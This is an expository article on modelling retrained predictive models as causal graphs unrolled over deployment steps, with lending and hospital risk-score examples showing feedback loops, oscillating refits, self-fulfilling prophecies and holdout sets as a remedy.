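# Causal graphs unrolled over time for predictive models that are deployed and retrained

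## A retrained predictor drawn as a causal graph over time

A causal graph is a diagram whose points stand for quantities and whose arrows run from causes to their effects. The standard rules for calculating with such a graph require it to be acyclic, meaning that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Predictive models in regular use tend to break this requirement because the model affects the data and the data determine the next model. For example, a bank fits a model to records of past loans, lends according to its predictions, records who repays, and fits the model again to the new records. Unrolling the graph over time removes the cycle. Each round of use, observation and refitting is a deployment step, written $t$. Every quantity gets one copy per step, and arrows run only within a step or from an earlier step to a later one.

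*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) defines performativity as the causal influence of a prediction on its target. It traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Performativity can make a prediction more or less likely to come true. A video service that expects a visitor to like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service that reports a clear road sends drivers there, which congests it.

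Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in 2020 under the name performative prediction. In ordinary supervised learning an analyst chooses parameters $\theta$, the numbers that fix how a model turns features into predictions, so as to minimise the average error, or risk, on data from one fixed distribution. Performative prediction makes the distribution depend on the model. A distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ returns the distribution of features and outcomes that follows once somebody deploys $\theta$, and retraining becomes

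$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathrm{Risk}\big(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)\big).$$

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) presents this cycle of training, deploying and retraining as the universal way of coping with performativity. A stable point is a model that the cycle returns unchanged. Whether retraining reaches one depends on conditions discussed below, in the examples of loan applicants and departing users.

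By design, the map specifies no mechanism for the shift, so the same symbol covers applicants who change their behaviour, refusals that hide outcomes from the record, and customers who leave. Drawing a causal graph requires choosing among these mechanisms.

### Observing a value, setting it, and replacing a rule

A Bayesian network is a way of writing a joint probability distribution (the probabilities of all combinations of values of several variables) as a product of small pieces. Lattimore and Ong (2018), in *A Primer on Causal Analysis*, start from the fact that any joint distribution factorises into conditional probabilities, one per variable, each conditional on the variables that come earlier in some chosen order. Where a variable depends on only some of the earlier ones, the rest drop out. Draw an arrow into each variable from those that remain, its parents, and the result is an acyclic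 graph with

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i),$$

where $\mathrm{pa}_i$ stands for the values of the parents of $X_i$.

If air pressure drives both a barometer reading and a storm, the joint probability of all three is $P(\text{pressure})\,P(\text{reading}\mid\text{pressure})\,P(\text{storm}\mid\text{pressure})$. A network with arrows from reading to pressure and from pressure to storm describes the correlations equally well, because both graphs imply that once the pressure is known, the reading gives no further information about the storm.

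A causal Bayesian network adds a stipulation about what an arrow means. If $A$ points to $B$, an intervention that changes $A$ can change $B$, while an intervention on $B$ leaves $A$ alone. Only the graph with pressure at its root then survives, since nobody raises the air pressure by pushing the needle. The barometer is an example from Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, a paper first published in 1994. Ordinary conditioning treats "the reading was $x$" and "somebody set the reading to $x$" alike, though only the first bears on the weather. Pearl writes the second as $do(X_i = x_i')$ and gives its effect on the whole distribution:

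$$P\big(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid do(X_i=x_i')\big)=\frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(x_i'\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)} \quad\text{if } x_i=x_i',\ \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The division cancels the factor that governed $X_i$ before the intervention. In the graph, this removes the arrows into $X_i$ and leaves everything else in place. For the barometer, this leaves $P(\text{pressure})\,P(\text{storm}\mid\text{pressure})$, so the probability of a storm is unchanged. The formula depends on the substantive assumption that an intervention overrides one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged.

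Banks and hospitals usually adopt rules rather than force a variable to a single value. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2020) therefore distinguishes the atomic intervention $do(T=1)$, which gives everyone a loan, from the policy intervention $do(f_T \to \pi)$, which replaces the function $f_T$ that produced the decision $T$ with another function $\pi$. In the graph, a policy intervention removes the arrows into the decision and adds arrows from the new rule's inputs (*General Identification of Dynamic Treatment Regimes Under Interference*, 2020). An atomic intervention is the special case in which the rule gives the same value whatever its inputs. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) treats both interventions as replacements of a mechanism, following a 2020 formulation by Correa and Bareinboim that also allows probabilistic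 rules.

### Unrolling a two-slice network

Dynamic Bayesian networks carry the factorisation over to variables that change with time; *Relational Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2011) credits them to Dean and Kanazawa in 1989. Friedman, Murphy and Russell (2013), in *Learning the Structure of Dynamic Probabilistic Networks*, a paper that dates from 1998, build one from two small networks. A prior network gives the distribution of the variables at time 0. A transition network covers two adjacent slices, a slice being the set of all variables at one time, and assigns parents to each variable in the later slice; those parents may lie in either slice. Unrolling means copying the later slice as often as the question demands, with its arrows and its conditional probabilities, so that

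$$P(\mathbf{x}_0,\dots,\mathbf{x}_T)=P_0(\mathbf{x}_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}P_{\to}(\mathbf{x}_{t+1}\mid \mathbf{x}_t).$$

Friedman and his co-authors note that time 0 is often just when someone began keeping records, and that an unobserved past may already have correlated the variables by then. The first slice may therefore need arrows that no later slice has, which matters for deployed models.

Blondel, Arias and Gavaldà (2016), in *Identifiability and Transportability in Dynamic Causal Networks*, observe that classic dynamic Bayesian networks do not define interventions, and propose a causal analogue that does. Their running example has two roads between the same two cities. Weather affects the traffic on each road, traffic determines the day's delay, and the delay influences which road drivers choose the next day. This can be drawn as a small graph with a cycle, where the label "+1" marks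 the arrows from delay to the next day's traffic. Unrolled over time, it becomes an infinite acyclic graph, which a traffic authority can use to work out how a traffic cap on one road today would change the delay several days later. *Path Dependent Structural Equation Models* (2020) likewise requires the prior and transition networks to both be causal graphs. *Industrial-Grade Time-Dependent Counterfactual Root Cause Analysis* (2024) uses the name "dynamic causal Bayesian network" and distinguishes arrows within a time slice from arrows between slices.

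### The template for deployment and retraining

For a retrained predictor, one slice is one deployment step, and six variables suffice for most purposes.

| Variable | What it stands for | Direct causes | Copies per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_t$ | Population state: whatever in the population carries over between steps, observed or not | $S_{t-1}, \hat Y_{t-1}, Y_{t-1}$ | One per person, plus any shared part |
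| $X_t$ | Features the model receives | $S_t$ | One per person |
| $\theta_t$ | Parameters of the deployed model | $D_{t-1}, \theta_{t-1}$ | One |
| $\hat Y_t$ | Prediction, with any decision that follows from it by rule | $X_t, \theta_t$ | One per person |
| $Y_t$ | Outcome | $S_t, X_t, \hat Y_t$ | One per person |
| $D_t$ | Data set kept for retraining | $X_t, \hat Y_t, Y_t$ | One |

Over $H$ steps the joint distribution is

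$$P(S_1,\theta_1)\prod_{t=1}^{H}P(X_t\mid S_t)\,P(\hat Y_t\mid X_t,\theta_t)\,P(Y_t\mid S_t,X_t,\hat Y_t)\,P(D_t\mid X_t,\hat Y_t,Y_t)$$
$$\times\prod_{t=1}^{H-1}P(\theta_{t+1}\mid D_t,\theta_t)\,P(S_{t+1}\mid S_t,\hat Y_t,Y_t).$$

The first line begins with $S_1$ and $\theta_1$ together because their pasts are unobserved. Unless the first model came from an entirely different setting, it already reflects the population it is deployed on.

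Within a step, $S_t \to X_t$ represents measurement, such as a credit file or a blood test recording part of a person's condition. The arrows from $X_t$ and $\theta_t$ into $\hat Y_t$ represent the model making its prediction. $\hat Y_t \to Y_t$ is the immediate performative effect, as when a visitor watches a video because it came first in the list. $S_t$ has its own arrow into $Y_t$ because people's circumstances affect outcomes in ways that the features miss. $\hat Y_t \to D_t$ is there because decisions based on the prediction determine which outcomes are recorded, and may also affect the outcomes themselves. For example, a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

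The arrow $D_t \to \theta_{t+1}$ represents the retraining rule, which maps past data to new parameters. Unlike most causal mechanisms, this rule is written as code, so it is a known function apart from random choices during training, such as the order of the examples. A company can also intervene on it by retraining less often, mixing in older data, or stopping retraining. The extra arrow $\theta_t \to \theta_{t+1}$ is needed only when training starts from the old model instead of from scratch.

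The arrow $\hat Y_t \to S_{t+1}$ represents a prediction's effect on people after the step has ended. A refusal may push an applicant towards a lender that charges more, and a run of poor recommendations may drive a user away. The arrow $Y_t \to S_{t+1}$ represents the effect of outcomes, as when a default lowers a credit score. A prediction can therefore affect later predictions both through the data and the next model and through the people. If a company stops retraining, it closes only the route through the model, and the frozen model keeps changing the population it scores.

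The basic form of performative prediction omits the route through the people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the distribution map stateless, meaning that a given model produces the same distribution whenever it is deployed. In the template, this amounts to deleting the arrows into $S_{t+1}$ and giving every $S_t$ the same distribution. Unlike the template, the map allows features to react to the model within a step, as when applicants learn the lending rule and rearrange their finances before they apply. A graph for that case needs an additional arrow $\theta_t \to X_t$.

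*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) classifies feedback loops by what the decision alters, and its types correspond to paths in the template. Outcome feedback follows $\hat Y_t \to Y_t \to D_t$. Individual feedback, in which a change in a person's characteristics enters later training, follows $\hat Y_t \to S_{t+1} \to X_{t+1}$. Sampling feedback, in which some groups shrink or vanish from the training data, follows the same path if group sizes count as part of the population state. Model feedback, in which training data depend on decisions made from earlier predictions, includes the arrow $\hat Y_t \to D_t$.

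### Why the loop has no meaning within a single slice

Without the time subscripts, the template would contain the cycles $\theta \to \hat Y \to Y \to D \to \theta$ and $\hat Y \to S \to X \to \hat Y$. The product of its conditional probabilities would then no longer be a probability distribution.

For example, in a crude version of the traffic service, let 1 mean a jam and 0 a clear road. The service predicts whatever it recorded last, and drivers crowd a road that it predicts will be clear and avoid one that it predicts will be jammed. Without time subscripts, the two mechanisms are $\hat Y = Y$ and $Y = 1-\hat Y$. No pair of values satisfies both, so the product $P(\hat y\mid y)\,P(y\mid \hat y)$ is 0 for all four pairs, and the "probabilities" sum to 0. If the outcome instead copies the prediction, as when people watch a video because the service promotes it, both $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$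 satisfy the equations, each with product 1, and the sum is 2.

Adding time subscripts removes the difficulty. The mechanisms become $\hat Y_{t+1}=Y_t$ and $Y_t = 1-\hat Y_t$. A first prediction of 0 leads to a jam, which leads to a prediction of 1, which leads to a clear road, and the cycle repeats. The service is wrong every day, but the distribution over its history is well defined.

One can still read a cyclic graph as describing an equilibrium, where prediction and outcome have settled down. This reading has a drawback for anyone interested in interventions. Blondel (2023), in *Causal Discovery and Prediction*, warns that some causal relations may no longer be visible once a system has reached equilibrium, and that an intervention can push the system out of equilibrium and make those relations active again.

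Blondel also observes that cyclic dependence can usually be made directional again by observing it on a fine enough time scale. This is fairly easy for retrained models because each release has a date, but someone still has to choose the length of a time step. If drivers react to a forecast within the hour and engineers refit the model once a month, a monthly step combines many rounds of reaction into the single arrow $\hat Y_t \to Y_t$. This does no harm when the question is about the monthly total, but it is misleading when the question is about a particular morning.

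### Many people, one model

A deployed model scores many people at once, and the diagram so far has hidden this by writing $X_t$ or $Y_t$ for all of them together. Creager and colleagues make it visible in their drawing of a repeatedly retrained classifier, a case due to Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues. Features, labels and predictions carry an index $i$ for the individual as well as a $t$ for the step, while the parameters carry only the $t$. In the template, $X_{i,t}$, $\hat Y_{i,t}$ and $Y_{i,t}$ are individual-level nodes, and $\theta_t$ and $D_t$ are model-level nodes. The population state has parts of both kinds, since savings belong to a person and the relative sizes of groups belong to nobody in particular. With $n$ people in a step, the prediction factor becomes

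$$P(\hat Y_t \mid X_t,\theta_t)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(\hat Y_{i,t}\mid X_{i,t},\theta_t),$$

with the same $\theta_t$ in every term.

The graph distinguishes two interventions that are easy to confuse. The intervention $do(\hat Y_{i,t}=\hat y)$ changes one person's prediction without changing the model, while $do(\theta_t=\theta')$ replaces the model and may therefore change everyone's prediction. Pearl's paper treats the function governing a variable as an additional parent of that variable, and $\theta_t$ is such a parent. Including it in the graph makes deploying another model an atomic intervention on $\theta_t$ rather than a policy intervention on the prediction. In Pearl's construction the added parent has no causes, but here there is an arrow from $D_{t-1}$ to $\theta_t$, which creates most of the difficulties in the cases that follow.

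The two levels also supply very different amounts of evidence. A bank that scores 100,000 applicants a quarter and refits its model every quarter for three years would accumulate 1.2 million predictions and twelve models. The predictions provide a very large sample for studying how a prediction affects a person. To study how a model affects its successors, the bank has only the twelve models, which form a single chain in which each model depends on the one before.

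Hardt and Mendler-Dünner contrast macroeconomics, where one central forecast moves the aggregate, with performative prediction, where individual predictions have causal effects that add up. In the template, this corresponds to $\theta_t$ affecting each person's outcome at step $t$ only through that person's own prediction. If that holds, an analyst who knows how a prediction changes one person's outcome can work out how another model would have affected the whole population in that step. The traffic service violates this strong assumption, because one driver's delay depends on the routes other drivers take in response to their forecasts. A correct graph for traffic would need arrows from $\hat Y_{j,t}$ to $Y_{i,t}$ for different drivers $i$ and $j$. Even when outcomes do not interfere within a step, they do across steps, because each person's record enters $D_t$, which affects the model that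 scores everyone next time. In a large data set, though, any one record will have only a slight effect.

### Two steps of lending

A lending model by Lydia Liu and colleagues (2018), which Creager and colleagues redraw as a causal graph, illustrates the remaining terms. The bank grants or refuses a loan by applying a rule to the applicant's credit score. The score then rises if the applicant repays, falls if the applicant defaults, and stays the same if there was no loan. With a refit and a second round, the model fits the template. $S_1$ is the applicant's financial condition, including the score; $X_1$ is the score as the bank reads it; $\hat Y_1$ is the predicted chance of repayment, together with the approval decision made by applying a cutoff to it; $Y_1$ is repayment or default. $D_1$ holds the scores, the decisions and, for approved applicants only, the outcomes. The bank computes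 $\theta_2$ from $D_1$, and the applicants' changed scores become part of $S_2$.

The *horizon* is the number of deployment steps in the unrolled graph, which is two here. A graph with a horizon of one would show how $\theta_1$ affects the first round of lending but not how it affects the next model's decisions, which first appear at step 2.

*Markov order* is the number of earlier steps from which a variable receives direct arrows. In the example it is one, because step 1 is the only earlier step with arrows into step 2. If the bank instead refits on all its past records, $\theta_3$ receives arrows from both $D_1$ and $D_2$, and the order grows with every step. Redefining $D_t$ to include $D_{t-1}$ brings the order back to one, but $D_t$ then grows with every step. *Causal Identification in Time Series Models* (Jahn, Karnik and Schulman, 2025) uses the related term *latency* for the longest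 time gap that any arrow spans, counting links due to unobserved common causes. Friedman and colleagues note that the observed part of a Markovian process may not be Markovian. For example, if the bank sees scores but not savings, last quarter's score may help predict repayment even when this quarter's score is known.

*Parameter tying* is the assumption that the same conditional distribution governs a variable at every step. In lending, applicants in the same condition, with the same score and the same decision, repay with the same probability in both rounds. The overall repayment rate can still change. Blondel and colleagues call this property time-invariance and compare it with the planets, which change position while the laws of their motion stay the same. Researchers who work on dynamic Bayesian networks often call it stationarity, a name that can lead readers to confuse it with a weaker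 condition.

That weaker condition is *structural stationarity*, which requires the same arrows to recur at every step but lets the mechanisms behind them change. Jahn and colleagues define their periodic causal graphs this way and explicitly let the functions differ from one time to the next. *Causal Temporal Regime Structure Learning* (2023) applies a version, which it calls causal stationarity, separately within each of several regimes. A recession between the two rounds of lending would raise the default rate at every score, so parameter tying would fail for $Y_t$, but every arrow would remain in place. Retraining does not violate parameter tying, because it changes the value of $\theta_t$ and leaves the function $P(\hat Y_t \mid X_t,\theta_t)$ the same. Parameter tying would fail for $\hat Y_t$ or $\theta_t$ only if the code itself changed, through a new type of model or a new retraining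 rule.

A causal quantity is *identifiable* if the graph and the distribution of the observed variables determine its value. In Jahn and colleagues' formulation, one knows the graph and the full observed distribution, but not the functions or noise that generated it. For the bank, the quantity might be $P(Y_2\mid do(\theta_1=\theta'))$, the distribution of second-round repayment if the first model had been $\theta'$. If two sets of mechanisms have the same graph and observed distribution but give different values for this quantity, no amount of observed data can determine it. Some algorithms use the graph to decide whether a quantity is identifiable, and their computational requirements are discussed later.

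*Positivity*, or overlap, is the condition that every treatment value of interest has a non-zero probability in every observed situation. Pearl's formula for $do$ needs this condition because it divides by $P(x_i'\mid\mathrm{pa}_i)$. *Markov categories, causal theories, and the do-calculus* (2022) notes that Pearl's general rules for such calculations also assume a positive distribution before the intervention. The parents of $\hat Y_1$ are the score and the model, and the bank has both on file. If positivity held, the bank could estimate the effect of an approval by comparing approved and refused applicants who have the same score and faced the same model. A sharp cutoff violates positivity, so there are no such pairs. If $\theta_1$ refuses everyone with a score of 550, the probability of approval at 550 is zero and the formula divides by zero. Data on more applicants under the same model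 would not help, because none with that score would be approved.

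## A hospital risk score refitted after doctors have acted on it

Hospitals use risk scores to estimate how likely a patient is to suffer a bad event, such as an emergency admission in the coming year. Doctors see the score and try to prevent the event, so when analysts later refit the score, the recorded outcomes reflect what doctors did in response to the old one. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, drew this loop as an acyclic graph over successive refits and worked out what happens if nobody corrects for it. They use the term "naive updating" for replacing the old score with one fitted to the latest data without this correction.

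Liley and colleagues use a realistic example, a score for emergency admissions in England that Rahimian and colleagues proposed in 2018. The score was not in common use there, so doctors' responses to it had not affected its original training data. Liley and colleagues imagine a yearly cycle in which general practices receive scores in January, act on them by the start of February, and then see who goes to hospital before the end of November. Analysts fit a new score in December. They call each deployment step an epoch, so an epoch here is one year. Epochs are numbered $e = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, and no score is in use during epoch 0.

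### Three kinds of covariate and two moments in the year

Covariates are the facts about a patient that bear on the risk. Fixed covariates, $X^s$, such as age and the time since the last emergency admission, enter the score, but nobody can change them within the year. Actionable covariates, $X^a$, such as medication, also enter the score, and doctors can change them. Latent covariates, $X^\ell$, affect the risk and may respond to treatment, but the score does not include them. In the admissions example, these are blood pressure and heart function. The paper acknowledges that the division is rough, since treating a patient's blood pressure may also change their medication.

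Each covariate has two values per epoch: $X_e(0)$ in January, when the analysts compute the score, and $X_e(1)$ in February, after any intervention. The outcome $Y_e$, which is 1 for an admission, depends only on the February values, but the analysts see only the January ones. The single arrow from prediction to outcome in the previous section's template becomes a path here, from the prediction to the February covariates and then to the outcome.

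In epoch 0, the first arrows show the analysts receiving the January values of the fixed and actionable covariates. There is no score to act on yet, so the covariates keep the same values in February, when a function $f$ maps them to a probability of admission. The analysts then receive the outcomes and fit the first score, $\rho_0$, for use in epoch 1.

Epoch 1 starts with new patients. The analysts use their January values to compute $\rho_0$ for each patient. Based on this score, two intervention functions, $g^a$ and $g^\ell$, change the actionable and latent covariates, while the fixed covariates stay the same. The February values then determine admissions through $f$. In December the analysts fit $\rho_1$ to the January covariates and the outcomes. Epoch 2 repeats these steps with $\rho_1$, and only the score passes from one epoch to the next.

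### What the second score estimates

The first score estimates $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]$ under ordinary care. The second estimates

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid X, do(\rho_0(X))\big],$$

where $do(\rho_0(X))$ means that somebody computes the first score and gives it to the doctors. The extra term can look redundant, because a patient's covariates already determine the value of $\rho_0(X)$. But a number that nobody has computed cannot change a prescription. Giving it to the doctors opens a second causal path from $X$ to $Y$, and the analysts fit $\rho_1$ with that path open.

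Liley and colleagues illustrate the result with a drug that raises the risk of admission. Suppose patients who take it have a 40% risk, and would have a 20% risk without it. The score fitted to the epoch 0 data, $\rho_0$, is therefore high for these patients, and in epoch 1 their doctors withdraw the drug. The analysts' file holds January's covariates, so it still lists the patients as taking the drug, but only 20% of them are admitted. The refitted score, $\rho_1$, therefore gives patients on the drug a risk of 20%, which makes the drug look harmless. This estimate is correct for such patients when their doctors have $\rho_0$. But once $\rho_1$ replaces $\rho_0$, the doctors no longer have the warning, so they leave patients on the drug and the risk returns to 40%.

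A larger sample would not help, since the second score is an accurate estimate of a different quantity.

### From one refit to many

To see where repeated refitting leads, take a patient with given January values $x^s$ and $x^a$. In epoch $e$ the doctors hold the score $\rho_{e-1}(x^s,x^a)$. They change the actionable covariate to $g^a(\rho_{e-1},x^a)$ and the latent one to $g^\ell(\rho_{e-1},X^\ell)$, and $f$ gives the resulting risk. If the new score fits the data perfectly, it equals the average of that risk over the latent covariate, which the analysts cannot see:

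$$\rho_e(x^s,x^a)=\mathbb{E}_{X^\ell}\Big[f\big(x^s,\;g^a(\rho_{e-1},x^a),\;g^\ell(\rho_{e-1},X^\ell)\big)\Big]=h(\rho_{e-1}).$$

For fixed $x^s$ and $x^a$, only $\rho_{e-1}$ on the right-hand side changes between epochs. The loop therefore amounts to applying one function $h$ repeatedly for each kind of patient.

The slope of $h$ decides what happens. With a single actionable covariate and no latent one, the chain rule gives

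$$h'(z)=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x^a}\cdot\frac{\partial g^a}{\partial z}.$$

The first factor is positive, because Liley and colleagues code covariates so that higher values mean more risk. The second is negative, because they assume that a higher score leads to more treatment. So $h$ slopes downwards and has exactly one fixed point, a value $z_0$ with $h(z_0)=z_0$.

The theorem shows that if $h'(z_0)\le -1$, the scores approach a permanent alternation between two values, unless the first score happens to equal $z_0$. It also shows that the scores converge if they enter an interval that $h$ maps into itself and on which the absolute value of its slope stays below some constant less than 1. The paper expresses this second condition in terms of how strongly treatment responds to the score and how strongly risk responds to treatment, whose combined effect must be small enough. Convergence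 and alternation between two values are the only possible long-run outcomes, because applying a decreasing function twice preserves order. Every second score therefore moves in one direction only and, since it must stay between 0 and 1, approaches a limit.

The first part is slightly too strong when the slope is exactly $-1$. The function $h(z)=1-z+(z-0.5)^3$ has that slope at its fixed point of 0.5, but its scores still converge slowly to 0.5. Only a slope strictly below $-1$ guarantees that the scores don't converge.

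Two straight lines show both kinds of behaviour. In each case the patient's untreated risk is 0.8, which is also the first score.

| Score fitted in epoch | $h(z)=0.8-0.5z$ | $h(z)=0.8-z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.8 |

More effective treatment makes the scores less stable. On the first line, doctors who see a score of 0.8 treat the patient and halve the risk, so the refit gives 0.4. Doctors who see 0.4 treat less, so the risk rises to 0.6, and later scores swing less each time as they approach $0.8/1.5\approx 0.53$. On the second line, treatment is strong enough to remove the whole risk, so the refit gives 0. The following year nobody treats the patient, the risk returns to 0.8, and the scores keep alternating between 0.8 and 0.

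The recursion runs separately for each combination of covariates, so one hospital's scores can converge for some combinations and oscillate for others. This happens in a simulated example by Liley and colleagues, where doctors move a fixed amount of effort from patients with scores below one half to patients with scores above it.

The limit of 0.53 is stable because it correctly predicts the risk that remains after doctors have acted on it. But it is well below the untreated risk of 0.8, so it prompts milder treatment than the patient's condition calls for. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) describes a patient whose risk of a blood clot is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If treatment is proportional to assessed risk, the score and the patient's actual risk might both settle at 30%, however cheap the treatment is.

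Liley and colleagues also give a counterexample showing that a score can predict its own consequences perfectly without making the best use of doctors' limited budget for intervention. In the example, there are two equally common kinds of patient, and the stable score leads to an event rate of 0.428. With the same budget, a cruder score that assigns 0 to the low-risk kind and 1 to the high-risk kind leads to a rate of 0.423.

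### Why a better procedure can look worse

So far the analysts have fitted each score perfectly. In practice, hospitals often refit a score because statisticians have a better method. Liley and colleagues show that people can then blame the better method for effects that the doctors' actions caused.

The example has one fixed and one actionable covariate, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. Untreated risk is a logistic function of their sum, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. In epoch 0 the analysts use a crude procedure with only two risk levels, one for patients whose sum is above zero and one for everybody else. One training set of 100 patients gave levels of 0.733 and 0.200. In epoch 1 the analysts switch to logistic regression, which has the same form as the untreated risk function. If doctors never intervened, the switch would reduce the average gap between score and true risk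 from 0.124 to 0.056.

But doctors do intervene, and they shift the actionable covariate by $3-6\rho_0$. This lowers it by about 1.4 for patients with the high score and raises it by 1.8 for the rest, who now get less attention. As a function of January's covariates, the risk no longer follows an S-curve. It climbs to about 0.86 just below a sum of zero, drops to about 0.20 just above it, and climbs again. Logistic regression cannot reproduce the drop. Its predictions differ from the risk patients actually face in epoch 1 by 0.197 on average, a larger error than the crude procedure's the year before.

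A hospital that compared the two years would conclude that the old procedure was better, and might go back to it. According to the paper, the hospital should fit both procedures to data from the same epoch before drawing any conclusion, so that the same interventions affect both.

### Which assumption carries which conclusion

The second score is biased whenever doctors act on the first score, their actions affect the outcome, and the analysts pair that outcome with covariates from before the action. An unrolled graph with two epochs is enough to show this bias, while the claims about convergence and oscillation also require assumptions about later epochs.

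Liley and colleagues assume that each epoch brings new patients whose January covariates follow the same distribution as before. This is the stateless case from the previous section, with no arrows into $S_{t+1}$. They justify the assumption by supposing that the effects of treatment wear off within the year, or that doctors redistribute a constant amount of treatment. They also argue that the same recursion holds if analysts follow the same patients from year to year and the effects of treatment are permanent. That extension seems safest without latent covariates, because permanent effects would otherwise change the distribution of latent values among patients with the same January record.

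The analysts also train on the last epoch only, which keeps the Markov order at one. The endless oscillation in the second example depends on this choice. Suppose they instead pool all past epochs, with equal numbers of patients in each. The first score is still 0.8, and doctors who see it bring the risk down to 0. The next score is the average of 0.8 and 0, which is 0.4. Doctors who see that score bring the risk to 0.4, so every later score stays at 0.4. Pooling ends the oscillation after one refit, though the score is only half the untreated risk. Liley and colleagues list the general behaviour under pooled data as an open problem.

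The third assumption is that the mechanisms $f$, $g^a$ and $g^\ell$ stay the same, which is parameter tying. With it, the slope of $h$ at one point settles the long run, and nobody needs to draw more epochs. Without it, $h$ differs from year to year, the graph needs a separate copy for each, and there may be no fixed point to approach. This assumption sits awkwardly with the reason for refitting, since hospitals update scores largely because they expect the link between covariates and risk to drift. Older data could in principle help to separate drift from the effects of treatment, but Liley and colleagues expect that this would usually require measuring covariates more often. (Google Flu Trends, discussed below, is a case of changing mechanisms.)

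For the scores to alternate between high and low, a high predicted risk must also lead to more treatment, and the treatment must help. Under some hospital policies, a high predicted risk leads to less treatment.

### Scores that lead doctors to withhold treatment

When a treatment is scarce or burdensome, doctors may reserve it for patients who are likely to do well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example from end-stage cancer. A centre that used to give everyone palliative radiotherapy restricts it to patients with the best predicted six-month survival. Its model correctly gives patients with fast-growing tumours a worse prognosis, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients who benefit most from it. Without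 it they die sooner, and the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before.

The usual measure of that separation is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. The analysis covers a simple setting with one deployment, no refit, a yes-or-no treatment and a single yes-or-no feature. Before deployment, either everybody receives the treatment or nobody does. Simulations from a logistic model over a range of treatment effects include harmful deployments in which the AUC rises by more than 0.1, and this can happen without extreme effects.

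Conversely, if nobody received treatment before and doctors now treat high-risk patients successfully, the AUC falls because the policy works. Liley and colleagues assume this kind of helpful treatment. A regulator who watches only predictive performance could therefore approve the harmful model and withdraw the useful one. Van Amsterdam and his co-authors raise this concern about American and European regulatory guidance, which they read as centring monitoring on predictive performance.

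They also prove a result about calibration. In a calibrated model, 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the outcome, for example. If a model is calibrated on the historical data and still calibrated after doctors start to use it, either it changed nobody's treatment or it changed treatment only where treatment has no effect. The stable score of 0.53 is consistent with this result, because it is calibrated while doctors use it but would have been far too low for the same patients before anyone had a score.

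*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes what can happen when a model is refitted after its predictions have led doctors to withhold treatment. The paper's hypothetical model helps to allocate ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, and doctors do not offer ECMO to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. Using data from 2015 to 2020, the model predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. These patients therefore go without ECMO from 2020 to 2025 and die, so the refitted model predicts 0% survival for this group.

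The function $h$ in the recursion now slopes upwards, so successive scores move in one direction instead of alternating, and there can be several stable points. Suppose that improvements in ECMO raise survival with ECMO to 30%, while survival without it stays at 0. A predicted survival of 30% would then be stable, since these patients would get ECMO and 30% would live. A prediction of 0 would also be stable, and a hospital that starts there would never collect the data needed to detect the improvement.

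The intensive-care paper also describes the opposite loop. A model warns that a patient with sepsis will develop low blood pressure within six hours, doctors prevent it with fluids and hydrocortisone, and later analysis counts the warning as an error. Xie, Zhang and Cheung (2026), in *When Prediction Shapes the Future*, find the same ambiguity in other records, such as flat sales, which may mean steady demand or a shortage that somebody forecast and prevented.

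This evidence is all proofs, simulations and invented cases. None of these papers follows a deployed score through several refits, so they show that the loops can occur but not how large they are in working hospitals.

### Removing one edge for some patients

Liley and colleagues suggest a holdout set as a remedy, and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues develop the idea. The hospital chooses some patients at random and computes no score for them, so their doctors treat them as they would have before the score existed. This removes the edge from the score to the interventions in the graph for these patients and leaves the other edges in place. Analysts then fit the next score only to the held-out patients, so it estimates the same quantity as $\rho_0$ did, the risk under ordinary care.

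Without such patients, that risk is generally not identifiable. In the first numerical example, analysts observe a risk of 0.4 among patients whose score was 0.8. The risk without a score might still be 0.8, with treatment halving it, or it might have drifted down to 0.4, with treatment having no effect. The records would be the same in both cases. Data from epoch 0 would distinguish them only if the risk had not changed since, and then the hospital would have had little reason to refit. Xie and colleagues want organisations to log every model version, forecast and action, but they acknowledge that analysts cannot learn from such a log alone what would have happened under a different action.

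Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues point out that analysts also cannot simply use patients who received a score and went untreated. Doctors often have an unrecorded reason for not treating a high-scoring patient, so these patients differ from the others. The score may even affect the care of held-out patients, if their doctors have learned from other cases which patients it flags. Where that is a concern, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning whole groups of doctors to work with or without the score.

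The size of the holdout set is a trade-off. Let $N$ be the total number of patients, $n$ the number held out, $k_1$ the average cost of a patient without a score, and $k_2(n)$ the average cost of a patient whose score comes from $n$ training cases. The total cost is

$$\ell(n)=k_1 n+k_2(n)\,(N-n).$$

If $k_2$ falls as $n$ grows, with diminishing returns, and eventually drops below $k_1$, there is a single best size. Suppose, for example, that $k_2(n)=c+a/n$, where $c$ is the cost under a perfect score and $a$ measures how much a small sample hurts. Setting the derivative of $\ell$ to zero gives

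$$n^*=\sqrt{\frac{aN}{k_1-c}}.$$

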